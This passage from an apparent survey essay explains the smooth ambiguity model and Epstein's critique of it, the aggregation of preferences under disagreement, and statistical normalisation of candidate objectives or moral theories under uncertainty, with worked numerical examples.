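The smooth model approaches maxmin as φ becomes more curved. If φ(x) = −e^(−αx), a larger α means more aversion to ambiguity. The bet on blue is as good as a known chance of 29.7% when α is 1, 10.6% when α is 10 and 1.1% when α is 100. The worst model largely determines the bet's value when α is large, because e^(−αx) shrinks much faster for the better models as α grows. If the worst model has credence μ_min, the bet's value can exceed its value under that model by at most ln(1/μ_min)/α, which goes to zero as α grows, however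 small μ_min is. An extremely averse agent therefore ignores how likely the worst model is, provided it has some positive credence.

Klibanoff and colleagues criticise maxmin because it doesn't separate beliefs from attitudes. An agent with a larger set of models may have less information, or it may have the same information and be more cautious. If the set must contain exactly the models the agent thinks possible, every agent has the same extreme attitude. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot, which plans for the worst reward function in a sample, has this problem too, because a designer can make it more cautious only by changing the sample.

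### Bets on which model is true

An agent's choices among ordinary bets may not reveal φ and μ. If φ is a straight line, for example, any two sets of credences with the same average model lead to the same choices. Klibanoff and colleagues therefore also use choices among bets on which model is true, such as a bet that the urn contains two blue balls. Because the agent maximises expected utility over these bets, its choices among them reveal μ and v, much as choices among ordinary gambles reveal beliefs and utility in Savage's theory. Choices among lotteries reveal u, and u and v together determine φ.

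These bets need not be stated in terms of probabilities. A manager who hears different forecasts from several experts could bet on which expert is the best informed. But some event must determine which forecast the manager would follow. Klibanoff and colleagues also assume that u and v stay the same when the agent's information changes. Without this assumption, someone could not measure φ in one situation and use it to predict choices in another.

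Epstein (2010), in *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, argued that the assumption about these bets is implausible. Suppose a second urn also has three balls, one labelled r and each of the others labelled b or g. The label on a ball drawn from it determines what goes into the first urn: one ball of each colour for r, one red and two blue for b, and one red and two green for g. People who avoid betting on blue because they don't know the odds should also avoid betting on b. But a bet on the label is a bet on which model is true, and an agent that maximises expected utility over such bets cannot make Ellsberg's choices among them.

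Epstein added that any difference between the urns should go the other way. Blue has at least a 1/9 chance, because there is a 1/3 chance of drawing r and then a 1/3 chance of drawing blue. Label b has no such minimum.

A variation on the experiment challenges the separation of attitudes from beliefs. In Scenario I, the second urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are labelled r and the rest b or g. In Scenario II, the agent also learns that there are at least 20 each of b and g. A bet on b should now be more attractive, because there is less ambiguity. But a bet on r is worth the same as before, and b and g are still equally good bets, so μ cannot have changed. If u belongs to the agent and stays fixed, only φ can account for the difference, so φ would reflect information as well as attitude. Economists would then have no justification for estimating φ from urn experiments and using it to explain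 asset prices.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, replied that Epstein had left out part of what the agent is uncertain about. They give the second urn six balls, two of them labelled r. The agent doesn't know how many of the other four are labelled b, so it should consider five models, one for each possible composition. The label is then an outcome with uncertain odds, like the colour.

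If the agent gives equal credence to the five compositions and φ is the square root, a bet on label b is as good as a known chance of 25.2%, and a bet on blue is as good as one of 31.2%. Both are below the 33.3% for red or for r, and the shortfall is larger for the label, as Epstein thought it should be. In Scenario II, the agent learns that there is at least one b and one g, so it rules out the two most extreme compositions. This changes only μ, and it raises the known chance equivalent to the bet on blue to 32.7%.

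Epstein had anticipated this move and argued that it only postpones the problem, because someone could design another experiment with bets on the new models, and so on indefinitely. He also argued that nobody can verify an assumption about these bets when the urn exists only in the agent's mind. Klibanoff and colleagues answered that the description of the problem must include all the agent's information, a standard rule that doesn't depend on how the experiment turns out. They pointed out that if the urn is imaginary, nobody can check Epstein's premise about the number of r balls either.

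The reply seems to deal with both scenarios, but it means the separation depends on an accurate list of the models the agent has in mind. A modeller who gets the list wrong, as Klibanoff and colleagues say Epstein did, will mistake a change in information for a change in attitude.

### Recovering the models from ordinary choices

*Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) shows how to infer the list from choices. It assumes that the true model is identifiable, meaning that some observable fact would reveal it almost surely. For example, a long enough series of tosses reveals a coin's bias, and someone can open Ellsberg's urn after the draw and count the balls. A full description of what happens then includes both the urn's composition and the ball's colour, so a bet on the composition becomes an ordinary bet.

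The method looks for events that satisfy the sure-thing principle. "The ball is not green" fails because changing the prize for green from nothing to $100 reverses many people's choice between red and blue. "The urn contains two blue balls" passes because, if two bets differ only when it is true, changing their shared payoffs for other compositions changes each V by the same amount and leaves their ranking the same. The events that pass are exactly those that would settle the agent's doubts about the odds. When betting on these events, the agent maximizes expected utility with the curve v, so μ and φ can be worked out as before.

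Denti and Pomatto prove that the agent's choices then determine μ uniquely, and determine u and φ up to the choice of unit and zero. This fails if φ is linear, because the choices then depend on the models only through their μ-weighted average. The theorem also requires that no single model has positive credence, so it doesn't cover an agent that considers only a few models.

Ozbek (2026), in *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, works with finitely many states and allows both beliefs and ambiguity attitude to vary with how well off the agent is. This is motivated by experimental evidence that people become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off, which could reflect a change in either beliefs or attitude. Ozbek's method takes a little utility from one state and adds some to another. If the same exchange rate leaves the agent indifferent whichever state loses utility, the two states belong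 to the same model, and the rate gives their relative probability. For example, if a loss of one unit exactly offsets a gain of two, the state with the loss is twice as likely. If the states belong to different models, no single rate works in both directions because φ is curved, and the compensation the agent requires reveals the weights on the models and the shape of φ.

### When the hypotheses are objectives

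All these methods assume that the agent has one utility function. Winning $100 has the same utility whatever the urn contains, so the numbers that go into φ are comparable. An agent that is unsure of its objective has a different utility function for each hypothesis, and each function has its own arbitrary unit and zero.

Klibanoff and colleagues prove that changing the unit of utility in the smooth model, say from u to 100u, leaves every choice the same if φ is changed to match. If φ is a square root, it doesn't even need to change. Suppose the two columns of scores in the three-option example were expected utilities under two probability models. Multiplying u by 100 multiplies both columns, and V becomes 18.97 for A, 12.65 for B and 20 for C, so the agent still chooses C. When the columns are candidate objectives, someone can multiply only the second. As before, the agent then switches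 to B, and because the same φ applies to both columns, it can't be adjusted to offset a change in only one.

The choice of zero point causes the same problem here, and extreme caution makes it worse. The lowest scores of A, B and C are 0, 0 and 4, so a maxmin agent chooses C. If we add 100 to the second candidate's scores, the lowest scores become 10, 0 and 4, and the agent chooses A. If we subtract 100 instead, they become −100, −90 and −96, and it chooses B. Neither change affects what the second candidate recommends. The worst case is therefore undefined until someone decides which levels of different objectives are equally bad.

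In the smooth model, choices can reveal μ because every hypothesis shares a single curve. Suppose we instead gave each candidate its own curve φ_i and adjusted that curve whenever the candidate's units changed. The height of each curve would then reweight the agent's credences, as a scale factor does for an agent that averages, and we could no longer separate attitudes from beliefs.

Bets on which hypothesis is true don't solve this. Alice could settle a bet on her robot's reward function by telling it which one she meant, but it is hard to imagine an event that would settle a bet on utilitarianism. Even when a bet can be settled, the value of the prize it pays may depend on which hypothesis is true. Klibanoff and colleagues' agent values a prize of $100 equally under every model, so its willingness to bet on a model reflects its credence. But if an agent uncertain about its objective would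 rather win $100 if the first candidate is correct than if the second is, it may think the first is more likely, or it may think that money does more good if the first is correct.

Certainty equivalents partly solve the problem of comparing candidate utility functions that have different scales. Suppose one candidate's utility is proportional to the amount of money and another's is the square root of the amount. An even chance of $100 or nothing is worth a sure $50 under the first and a sure $25 under the second. Multiplying the second candidate's utilities by 1,000 leaves its certainty equivalent at $25. The agent can then apply a curve to these sums or take the lowest. The second rule, called *cautious expected utility*, values a lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent across a set of utility functions. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) extends this rule to preferences that don't obey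 expected utility theory, and *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) uses the same worst-case sum for an investor who is unsure of their own utility function.

The rule works because all of these utility functions increase with money. Something that raises utility under one candidate but not under another can't serve as the common currency. Even where a common currency exists, using it assumes that one unit matters equally whichever candidate is correct. This is a normalisation, and a different currency would give a different one.

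### Combining tastes and beliefs

Economists have a separate literature on groups whose members disagree about both what is good and what is likely. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. When they don't, respecting unanimous preferences can be a mistake. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe two politicians, Ann and Bob, considering a reform. The status quo gives each of them a utility of 0. The reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state of the world, and Ann −70 and Bob 30 in the other.

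If Ann thinks that her good state has a probability of 0.8, and Bob thinks the same of his, the reform has an expected utility of 10 for each. They both want it, but only because they disagree about which state is more likely. The average of their utilities is −20 in both states. A planner who gives Ann any weight between 0.3 and 0.7, and Bob the rest, will find the reform worse than the status quo in either state. Economists call such agreement spurious unanimity.

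Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser (1979) and Philippe Mongin (1995) showed that if people have sufficiently varied tastes and different beliefs, and the planner must also maximise expected utility, the Pareto principle makes one person a dictator. Later authors allowed each person to have a set of plausible probability distributions instead of just one. Eric Danan and colleagues (2016) found that the planner can then give weight to everyone, as long as the sets all share at least one distribution.

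Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, showed that this depends on treating every distribution in a set as equally plausible. When plausibility comes in degrees, the planner has to ignore someone unless everyone considers the same distribution the most plausible. Two people whose best estimates of a probability are 0.50 and 0.51 don't meet this condition, however much their other views overlap.

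Kurata and Nakamura study the principle that if nobody judges one option at least as good as another, the planner must not do so either. Suppose Ann and Bob both accept any probability from 0.2 to 0.8, and judge one option at least as good as another only if it is so at every probability in this range. Neither will judge the status quo at least as good as the reform, because for each of them there is a probability in the range at which the reform is worth 10, more than the status quo. The planner therefore cannot endorse the status quo, even though weighting the two equally makes it better in both states. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when tastes are sufficiently varied, a planner who follows this principle can give weight to several people only if they share a single precise belief. They propose applying the principle only where tastes do not conflict.

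An agent that is unsure of its objective avoids most of this, provided it uses the same beliefs about outcomes for every candidate. It will face the problem if each candidate is paired with different beliefs, as might happen when a system learns its candidates from several people. But even where beliefs agree, the theorems establish only that the planner's utility is a weighted sum, not what the weights are. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that the weighted sum still holds approximately under small departures from the Pareto principle. If the planner never ranks a unanimously preferred option more than ε below its alternative, the planner's utility is within ε/2 of some weighted sum. He also notes that rescaling the individual utilities does not affect the result, because the weights can change to compensate. For the same reason, the result does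 not determine which weights are correct.

An agent can avoid choosing weights by preferring one option to another only when every candidate utility function ranks it higher. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), a companion to Kurata and Nakamura's paper, studies people who judge this way. The rule needs no common scale, but it often leaves options unranked. For example, it cannot rank any two of options A, B and C.

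When an agent must choose, economists usually go back to fixing the units of utility. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) averages people's beliefs and adds up their utilities after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives axioms for relative utilitarianism, the version in which beliefs don't differ. Neither rule has a curve φ. The smooth model can have one because its single utility function already provides a common scale.

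## How can candidate objectives be put on a common scale, and is the result fair?

Relative utilitarianism's 0-to-1 scale is one of many ways to fix the units. Philosophers have the same problem when comparing moral theories. Many favour maximising expected choiceworthiness, which is the formula for V(a) with a linear φ. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) points out that this rule requires a common scale.

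Two theories cannot always be put on a common scale by finding something they both value and making it worth the same under each, even when the theories are similar. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) compares utilitarianism with a prioritarian theory that adds up the square roots of people's lifetime wellbeing. Annie and Betty are both 16, and a drug would give each of them nine more years. Saving one of them adds 9 units under utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 under prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit seems to equal nine utilitarian ones. But if Annie and Betty were 64, saving one of them would add only 0.54 under prioritarianism, and one prioritarian unit would equal about 16.5 utilitarian ones.

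Sometimes the natural choice of unit lets one theory determine the decision even when the agent thinks that theory is almost certainly wrong. The philosopher Brian Hedden considers treating a unit of average happiness under average utilitarianism as equal to a unit of total happiness under total utilitarianism. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness must then adopt the policy unless it is more than 99.99999999% sure that average utilitarianism is correct.

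### Six ways to fix the unit

Statistical normalisation rescales the scores that each candidate objective gives to a set of options, so that a chosen statistic, such as the gap between the best and worst scores, is the same for every candidate. The method uses only these scores, not what the candidates are about.

The three-option example can't show how the methods differ, because both candidates assign the same scores, 0, 4 and 10, in different orders. Suppose we add an option D that scores −6 on the first candidate and 0 on the second. No sensible agent would choose D, since A is better on the first candidate and just as good on the second, but adding D changes the statistics the methods use to rescale the scores. The table uses the same credences as before, 0.6 and 0.4, and no curve.

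| Normalisation | Statistic it makes equal | First and second candidate | Value of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Best score minus worst | 16 and 10 | 0.375 and **0.400** |
| Max-mean | Best score minus mean | 8 and 6.5 | **0.750** and 0.615 |
| Mean-min | Mean minus worst score | 8 and 3.5 | 0.750 and **1.143** |
| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean | 34 and 16.75 | **1.029** and 0.977 |
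| Mean absolute difference | Average gap between two options | 8.67 and 5.67 | 0.692 and **0.706** |
| Median deviation | Average distance from the median | 5 and 3.5 | **1.200** and 1.143 |

Each scale factor is 1 divided by the statistic, except under variance normalisation, where it is 1 divided by the standard deviation. Under range normalisation, for example, A is worth 0.6 × 10/16. A ranks first under all six methods without D, but adding D puts B first under three of them.

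Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation for moral theories in 2000, calling it the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. He applied it to one decision at a time, treating the best available option as equally right under every theory and the worst as equally wrong. Amartya Sen had already objected to using the same rule to compare people's utilities, saying it was no fairer than setting the worst option to 0 and the sum of all scores to 1, which amounts to mean-min normalisation when everyone has the same number of options. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, also called the rule arbitrary and asked why Lockhart hadn't equalised the maximum and the mean instead.

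### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) introduced the last three methods in the table in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, and argued that the choice of method need not be arbitrary. They judge methods by the principle of equal say, which requires theories with equal credence to have, in some sense, equal influence over what the agent does.

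Max-mean and mean-min fail the test because reversing the sign of all a candidate's scores can change its scale factor. For the second candidate, this reversal reduces the distance from the mean to the best score from 6.5 to 3.5, so max-mean normalisation nearly doubles its scale factor. There is no obvious reason why the reversal should give the candidate more influence.

In the case against range normalisation, Sophie has 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong and almost everything is either permissible or forbidden. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad under the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is under the utilitarian one. She must therefore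 tell the truth, and the same would be true if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%. Variance normalisation gives the absolutist theory a narrower range because so many of its options are at the extremes.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues then give two formal arguments. The first treats a candidate's scores as the coordinates of a point, so the first candidate in the table is (10, 0, 4, −6). A candidate that gives every option the same score can't affect any decision, so they measure a candidate's influence by its distance from the nearest point with equal coordinates, here (2, 2, 2, 2). That straight-line distance is √136, or about 11.7. It equals the standard deviation of the scores times the square root of the number of options, so giving every candidate the same distance also gives them all the same variance.

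This depends on how we measure distance. Adding up the differences along each coordinate gives 20, which is four times the median deviation. Taking only the largest difference gives 8, which is half the range. So the argument equally supports normalising by median deviation if the first distance is right, or by range if the second is. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they admit it isn't obviously correct.

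Their second argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election when nobody knows how the others will vote. Suppose the agent already has an overall score for each option, and we add a tiny credence in a new candidate. This can reverse the order of two options only if their overall scores were nearly tied, and the further apart the new candidate scores them, the wider the range of near-ties it can reverse. A gap of 10 is therefore twice as likely to change the choice as a gap of 5. Averaging these chances over all pairs of options gives the mean absolute difference.

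But a candidate's influence arguably also depends on how much better the new choice is by its own standard. A gap of 10 is then twice as likely to matter as a gap of 5 and matters twice as much when it does, so it counts four times as much. Influence therefore grows with the square of the gap, and the average squared gap is proportional to the variance. Measuring the improvement is circular, though, because it requires the scale we are trying to choose. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require the improvement to be measured on the same scale the agent uses to decide, and prove that only variance normalisation then gives every candidate equal influence.

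They prefer variance because it is the only method that both arguments can support. The second argument also assumes that the agent averages without applying a curve, that every option is equally likely to rank highest before any credences are known, and that the chance of an option being available doesn't depend on which others are available.

The assumption that all options start out equal is doubtful for moral theories, which agree on a lot. Torturing people for fun is wrong under nearly all of them, so rating it as extremely bad will hardly ever change a decision, but the rating still raises a theory's variance and lowers its scale factor. Option D has the same effect in the table. It is never a serious contender, but adding it cuts the first candidate's scale factor by about 30% under variance normalisation and barely changes the second's.

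### One decision or all of them

Lockhart's rule is narrow, meaning it normalises afresh for the options in each decision. A broad rule fixes one scale for all decisions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow statistical method can lead to cycles. Their example has three candidates, with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| | R (0.4) | S (0.3) | T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
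| Option Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Option Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When there are only two options, every statistic depends only on the gap between them, so all the methods give the preferred option 1 and the other 0. The agent then adds up the credences on each side. It chooses Y over X and Z over Y, each by 0.7 to 0.3, but X over Z by 0.6 to 0.4, which makes a cycle. If we normalise once over all three options, we can use the scores in the table as they are. Z is then worth 1.1, Y 1.0 and X 0.9, so the cycle disappears.

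Sepielli showed that Lockhart's rule can also lead to a course of action that every theory ranks below the same available alternative. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that weights that change with the situation cause a related problem. If context can adjust an agent's credences freely enough, the agent will sometimes prefer one option to another that every theory ranks higher.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore favour a broad rule. They also argue that some decisions matter more under one theory than under another. Whether to tell a small lie may be trivial for a utilitarian and serious for a Kantian, but a narrow rule must give the decision equal stakes under both theories.

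MacAskill and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the paper with Cotton-Barratt, tentatively reach the opposite conclusion in a book published the same year. They think a broad rule is nearly impossible to use, since nobody knows where an option stands among all conceivable ones. They apply variance normalisation only to theories that cannot be compared, where a narrow rule cannot distort the relative stakes because there is no fact about them. They accept that the agent's choice between two job applicants may change when a third withdraws. This seems a serious drawback, although they doubt that anyone could exploit the resulting cycles in its choices for money.

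Both versions depend on how options are counted. If there are two equally good ways to carry out A, the first candidate's scores become 10, 10, 0, 4 and −6, and the second's become 0, 0, 10, 4 and 0. Under variance normalisation, A falls to 0.98 and B rises to 1.02, so the agent chooses B instead, only because there are two ways to do A. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a size, called a measure, which is divided up when the option is split. If each way of doing A has half of A's original measure, the agent chooses A again.

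Some rule must then determine the measure. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the agent's credences, before it has any evidence, about which options it will face. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that there is a principled way to choose a measure over infinitely many possible options. A measure does, however, let variance normalisation handle some theories that have no best or worst option, such as total utilitarianism, for which the range is undefined.

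### Armstrong's comparison of the methods

Stuart Armstrong worked on the same question with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord but reached a different view of the results. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he distinguishes individual normalisations, which set a candidate's scale from its own scores, from collective ones, which may also use the other candidates' scores and the credences. Bargaining solutions are mostly collective. Ties aside, every efficient compromise maximises some weighted sum of the candidates, so the two kinds of method differ only in how they set the weights.

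Neither kind can avoid the effect of option D in general. Armstrong reports that an efficient method can be independent of irrelevant alternatives, or immune to lying, only if it lets one candidate dictate every choice. Under any other efficient method, a candidate could sometimes do better by its own standard if the agent had false scores for it.

Range normalisation has the best formal properties of the individual methods, although it does badly in Sophie's case. It treats a candidate and its mirror image alike, and duplicate options don't affect it. Unlike variance and mean absolute difference normalisation, it also ignores irrelevant information.

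Armstrong normalises over policies, which are complete plans for what to do in every situation. Suppose the first candidate's scores depend only on what the agent does in one situation, and the second's only on what it does in another. Now suppose the agent will notice whether a document in the second situation is in blue or black ink, each equally likely. The colour affects neither candidate's scores, but a policy can now specify a different action for each colour. In the second situation, a random policy therefore averages the scores of two independent actions, which halves the second candidate's variance and raises its scale factor under variance normalisation by about 41%. The best, worst and mean values of the policies stay the same, so range, max-mean and mean-min normalisation are unaffected.

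Armstrong calls this a big worry, because it means an agent can't simply leave irrelevant details out of its model. He still finds range normalisation odd, because it gives importance to the worst policy, which the agent doesn't intend to follow. He prefers max-mean, which measures how much the agent can improve on a random policy.

A commenter suggested making one dollar worth the same under every theory, since this depends on realistic choices instead of remote extremes, but later noticed a flaw. If a theory has diminishing returns to money, spending less on it makes the next dollar more valuable by its standard. The normalisation then reduces the theory's weight, so the agent spends even less on it, and eventually nothing.

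### Scale factors and credences

When there is no curve, rescaling a candidate affects the agent's choices in the same way as changing its credence in that candidate, so an observer who saw only the choices couldn't tell which had changed. In *Probabilities, weights, sums*, Armstrong explains that probabilities and weights play the same role as long as the agent won't learn anything more about which reward function is correct. Suppose two agents both maximise 0.6 times the first candidate plus 0.4 times the second, and both choose A. One treats these numbers as credences, and the other treats them as the fixed importance of two genuine goals. If they learn that the second candidate is correct, the agent with credences switches to B, while the agent with two goals has no reason to change.

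If both agents think that only one candidate is correct, however, their choices can remain identical even after they receive new evidence. Suppose one has credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and scale factors of 1, and the other has credences of 0.5 and 0.5 and scale factors of 1.2 and 0.8. Evidence that is twice as likely if the second candidate is correct changes the ratio of the weights from 6:4 to 6:8 for both. Only their forecasts differ, because the first agent expects the first candidate to prove correct 60% of the time and the second expects 50%. A record of which candidates turned out to be correct could show that one of these credences was badly calibrated, but it would provide no evidence about the scale factors.

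### Can a theory really have low stakes?

Equalising the candidates' influence is a mistake if less is at stake under some of them than under others. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that counts all sentient creatures, and suppose that an animal's life has half the value of a human's. A world with 100 humans is worth 100 under both theories. Adding 800 animals leaves its value at 100 under the first theory and raises it to 500 under the second. If the only other option is an empty world, worth 0 under both, range normalisation divides the second theory's scores by five, so that a human life is worth only a fifth as much as under the first. Someone who came to believe that animals matter would have to conclude that humans matter less than they had thought.

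MacAskill and colleagues also describe a man who gradually becomes a nihilist. He first decides that art has no value, then that other people's happiness has none, and finally that his own has none. Under any statistical normalisation, each loss makes whatever remains more important, until the last value disappears and everything drops to zero at once. This conflicts with the natural description of him as seeing less and less value in the world.

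These cases suggest that two theories can rank every option and gamble the same way but imply different stakes. MacAskill and colleagues call the one with the higher stakes an amplified version of the other. For example, a woman who values her family more than strangers may come to value everyone equally because she decides either that family ties add nothing or that everyone is family. Both changes make her a utilitarian, but strangers matter more to her after the second.

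MacAskill and colleagues propose that choiceworthiness is a real quantity, like mass. Many philosophers think it makes sense to imagine a world just like ours in which everything has twice the mass, even though every comparison between objects would come out the same. Similarly, an option could have twice as much choiceworthiness if one theory is correct as it has if another is. On this view, all theories share a single scale, and choosing a scale factor for a theory means deciding how much credence to give each amplified version of it.

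According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear what evidence could make one version of a theory more credible than another if the two agree about every option. MacAskill and colleagues would choose between them using the ordinary methods of ethics, such as intuitions about cases and the reasons that led someone to the theory. These methods may help the woman with the family, but they are unlikely to determine the ratio of a Kantian's stakes to a utilitarian's.

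Amplified theories also let one theory dominate again. An agent that averages over versions of a theory uses their average stakes as its scale factor. If it has 99% credence in a version with stakes of 1 and 1% in a version with stakes of 1,000, the average is almost 11. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) takes this kind of dominance as a reason to reject expected choiceworthiness and look for other rules. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They think it would have been absurd to treat that outcome as less bad because it would otherwise have dominated the decision. They accept that letting tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide everything is a problem, but they consider it a problem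 for decision theory in general.

A more modest approach compares only theories that overlap. In Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Clara is sure that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does. A unit of beauty is the amount worth one unit of pleasure if both matter. If her credence that only pleasure matters is p, she can count each unit of pleasure as 1 and each unit of beauty as 1 − p. She needs no statistic to set a common scale, because nothing she is unsure about affects the value of pleasure.

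MacAskill and colleagues point out that shared values can also conflict. Suppose one theory values a unit of pleasure and a unit of knowledge equally, a second values a unit of knowledge and a unit of beauty equally, and a third values a unit of beauty at two units of pleasure. If every unit keeps its value from one theory to the next, a unit of pleasure is worth twice as much as itself. Tarsney answers that Clara must then have some further belief that explains why a unit's value changes between theories. This keeps her consistent, but it relies on a belief about how the theories compare, and the method was meant to provide that comparison.

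### Fairness when only one candidate is correct

Lockhart defended his rule as "a principle of fair competition among moral theories", like counting every vote equally however strongly the voters feel. But voters can complain if others get more votes because they have interests, which theories lack. Giving a false theory influence only makes the agent less likely to do what is right. MacAskill and colleagues agree with Sepielli that "one cannot be unfair to a theory", and think equal influence is irrelevant to working out how theories actually compare.

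The complaint is real when the candidates are the preferences of several people, because each set of preferences belongs to someone and none of them has to be false. One person's preferences may be so intense that they would outweigh everyone else's in an unscaled sum. The others could reasonably ask for a limit on that person's influence even if the intensity is genuine, and relative utilitarianism provides one.

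For a single agent with one correct objective, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a different reason for equal say. If the agent is very confident in any theory, its way of handling uncertainty shouldn't generally recommend things that are very bad under that theory. Equal say keeps a choice of units from overruling the agent's best-supported view. The guarantee is weak, because their second argument equalises influence only on average and before the credences are known, much as Armstrong's robot was fair only ex ante. A theory with equal say in this sense can still be outweighed in every decision the agent actually faces.

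Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say has any bearing on how they really compare. Equal say is easiest to defend when there is no fact about how the theories compare, because the agent must then use some scale and no scale can misrepresent the stakes. If there is such a fact and the agent has evidence about it, as Clara does about pleasure, equal say makes the agent ignore that evidence. For theories like utilitarianism and Kantianism, there may be a fact, but nobody knows how to find it. Equal say is a reasonable default there, but an agent that adopts it is guessing about the stakes, and the guess affects its choices as much as its credences do.

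## What happens when a concave curve and a normalisation are combined?

The argument that variance normalisation gives every candidate equal influence assumes an agent that averages without a concave curve. An agent with a curve also needs a zero point for each candidate, and moving one zero point can change both how cautious the agent is and how much influence that candidate has.

Suppose we add 90 to every score that the second candidate gives in the three-option example, so that A scores (10, 90), B (0, 100) and C (4, 94). The second candidate still ranks every option and gamble as before. The gaps between its scores are unchanged, so all six statistical methods would give it the same scale factor. The straight-line rule still picks A, which is worth 42 against 40 for B and C. The square-root rule previously picked C but now picks A, which is worth 5.69 against 5.08 for C.

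The square root is steep near 0 and much flatter near 90. Adding 90 to the second candidate's scores therefore shrinks the gap between its best and worst scores after the curve from 3.16 to 0.51, so it loses about five sixths of its influence. The curve is also almost straight between 90 and 100, so an even chance of 90 or 100 is worth a sure 94.93, nearly the average, whereas an even chance of 0 or 10 was worth only 2.5. Adding 90 to the first candidate's scores too restores the balance between the candidates, but A still beats C, by 9.79 to 9.70.

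### Units and zeros under different curves

The square root is a power curve, φ(x) = x^γ, with γ = 0.5. For any γ between 0 and 1,

φ(s(U − z)) = s^γ (U − z)^γ

The scale factor s comes out of the curve as a multiplier, so the agent behaves as if it had multiplied its credence in that candidate by s^γ. The zero point z stays inside the bracket and affects caution. A standard measure of the caution a curve produces is −φ″/φ′, the curve's rate of bending divided by its slope, which here equals (1 − γ)/(U − z). For a square root with its zero point at 0, this is 0.1 at a score of 5 and about 0.005 at a score of 95.

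Negative numbers have no real square root, so the designer has to set the zero point at or below the lowest possible score. Option D scored −6 on the first candidate and 0 on the second, so the designer has to lower the first candidate's zero point. If the designer moves it to −6 and keeps the units the same, B is worth 2.73, C 2.70 and A 2.40, and the agent switches from C to B because of D, an option it would never take.

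Prioritarians who use a power curve have to make the same choice about wellbeing. In *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, Adler and Treich (2015) say that the standard version of prioritarianism needs a ratio scale, on which only the unit is arbitrary, and that specifying such a scale is a normative choice.

An exponential curve, φ(x) = −e^(−αx), reverses the roles of the unit and the zero:

φ(s(U − z)) = −e^(αsz) · e^(−αsU)

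Now rescaling a candidate's scores multiplies the caution parameter α for that candidate, and shifting their zero point changes the candidate's weight. With α = 0.2 and the original scores, the agent picks C (−0.449) over A (−0.481). Adding 1 to the second candidate's scores multiplies its weight by 0.82, as if the agent's credence in it had fallen from 0.40 to 0.35, and A wins. Multiplying the second candidate's scores by 100 makes the agent a hundred times as cautious about that candidate. It still picks C, because the curve is so flat by 400 that the difference between scores of 400 and 1,000 hardly matters. The square-root agent switched to B after the same change.

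| Curve | Effect of the scale factor s | Effect of the zero point z |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Weight of s | None |
| Power, x^γ | Weight of s^γ | Changes both caution and weight |
| Exponential, −e^(−αx) | Multiplies α by s | Weight of e^(αsz) |

With a logarithm, the scale factor only adds a constant and drops out, but the zero point still matters, as it does for every curve except a straight line. If moving the second candidate's zero point never changed a choice, the agent would give up as much of the first candidate's score to raise the second from 0 to 1 as to raise it from 90 to 91, because a shift of 90 turns one trade into the other. The curve would then have to rise by the same amount over any two steps of equal length, which makes it a straight line. A designer who wants any caution across candidates must therefore choose zero points, and a rule such as variance normalisation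 sets only the units.

### Normalising before or after the curve

The order of the two operations matters too. Suppose four options score 0, 0, 0 and 16 on the first candidate and 9, 4, 1 and 0 on the second, with both zero points at 0, and the agent has credence 0.52 in the first candidate. If the agent normalises by variance first, it divides each candidate's scores by their standard deviation, which is 6.93 for the first and 3.5 for the second, and then takes square roots. The fourth option is then worth 0.52 × √(16/6.93) = 0.790 and the first option 0.48 × √(9/3.5) = 0.770, so the agent picks the fourth.

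If the agent takes square roots before normalising, the scores become 0, 0, 0 and 4 on the first candidate and 3, 2, 1 and 0 on the second. Their standard deviations are 1.73 and 1.12. The fourth option is now worth 1.20 and the first option 1.29, so the agent picks the first option.

In both orders the agent computes a weighted sum of square roots, but the weights differ. Normalising first divides each candidate's square roots by the square root of its spread, while normalising last divides them by the spread of the square roots themselves. The fourth option beats the first only if the second candidate's weight is less than 4/3 of the first candidate's. The ratio is 1.30 if the agent normalises first and 1.43 if it normalises last, so the choice changes. Range normalisation avoids the conflict when the worst option is the zero point, because a power curve maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1.

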